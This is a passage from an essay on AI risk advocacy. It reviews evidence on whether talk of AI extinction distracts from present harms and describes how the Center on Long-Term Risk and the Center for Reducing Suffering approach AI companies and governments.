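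Candidates mostly talked about other AI problems, including job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). This fits the argument of Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work in campaigning and policy, so they have a professional interest in the question, but they tested messages instead of relying on their own impressions.

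### Whether long-term risks crowd out present harms

Many critics make the opposite complaint, that warnings about extinction have been too successful and draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which replies to the editorial, notes that the *Washington Post* published a similar article a week later.

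This charge rests partly on factual claims, and researchers have tested some of them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans beforehand, which made it harder to pick out convenient results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones, and reading about catastrophe didn't reduce their concern about immediate risks.

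The experiments measured people's concerns after they read a few headlines. Years of repeated coverage might have a different effect, but the press has not concentrated on extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news from 27 countries and found that existential risks made up a small part of the reporting on AI's dangers. Journalists gave more space to harms to society, legal rights and people's thinking, and to harmful content. The sample included no Latin American countries.

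Neither study shows how politicians divide their time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that existential risk distracts from AI's current problems. One premise is that talk of existential risk leads politicians to write laws about future AI instead of today's. The paper finds the argument as a whole largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown alongside the discussion of extinction. There is also some suggestive evidence that concern about one kind of risk increases attention to others.

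Attention to extinction and attention to present harms grew together, but present harms might have received even more attention without the talk of extinction. Legislators have limited time and regulators have limited staff, and no experiment has measured how they would otherwise have used them. The available evidence therefore counts strongly against the charge that talk of extinction distracted the public from present harms, fairly strongly against the charge that it distracted the news media, and only weakly against the charge that it distracted government.

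Critics can also argue that present harms deserve priority without relying on the claim about distraction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that none of the developments needed for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence had been observed, and that governments should first deal with harms they can already demonstrate. Its data end in 2025, and AI has advanced very quickly since. The argument also assumes that a danger must be visible before it deserves much attention, which is reasonable for a problem that develops slowly but a poor rule if the first clear proof might be the disaster itself.

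Some policies serve both sides. A regulator with the power to inspect AI models could look for both discrimination and dangerous abilities, and Britain's biosecurity strategy covers ordinary outbreaks as well as extreme ones. The two sides compete most for staff and research money, where a post for one kind of expert may mean one fewer for another.

### How the suffering-focused groups approach policy

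The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) have no comparable record with governments. CLR has chosen to address AI companies instead. In its plan for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are meant to make failed bargaining between AI systems less destructive, DiGiovanni describes a "pitch" for technical staff who decide how these companies train and release models. Many of these staff will never have studied the game theory behind SPIs.

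In its pitch, CLR will explain what SPIs are and describe historical precedents and how they differ from AI. It will also give examples of current models reasoning badly about SPIs and explain why some of the research may be urgent. CLR hopes to add a checklist of early decisions that could make SPIs impossible later. At this stage, it will ask companies only for inexpensive, limited changes, such as including good explanations of SPIs in training text or adding an exception to a rule that would otherwise forbid SPIs.

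Even if avoiding such mistakes is good in itself, trying to prevent them could change a model's behaviour in other ways and do more harm than good. CLR therefore plans to focus on clear failures of reasoning rather than reshape how models bargain in general. It would share its test results with company safety teams and work with them on remedies.

This approach suits the problem, since engineers will settle many of the relevant details long before legislators hear of them. CLR has only nine staff, so it also helps that they need to persuade only a few people. But companies can ignore the advice without giving a reason, and if they accept it, outsiders may never find out, whereas a parliamentary committee at least publishes its evidence and gets a written reply.

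Anthropic's test of inoculation prompting is the best evidence so far of CLR's influence, and stronger evidence than a meeting would be. But CLR can't expect the same commercial interest in a safeguard against wars between future AI systems.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is moving closer to government policy. It argues that AI could help to reduce suffering on a large scale, but could also increase it, perhaps astronomically, by making misuse easier and speeding up other dangerous technologies. AI might also change which kinds of minds exist and what they can experience. Most AI policy concerns human safety, but CRS wants the norms, laws and institutions that govern AI to take account of animals too, and of artificial minds if they can suffer.

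CRS plans to start a working group, the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange (SAGE), in January 2027. SAGE and the researchers CRS hopes to hire would still have to work out what to ask for, so there is no proposal to track yet. CRS is also far smaller than GovAI, which had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, and would probably need allies among the existential-risk groups to get a government to consider a proposal.
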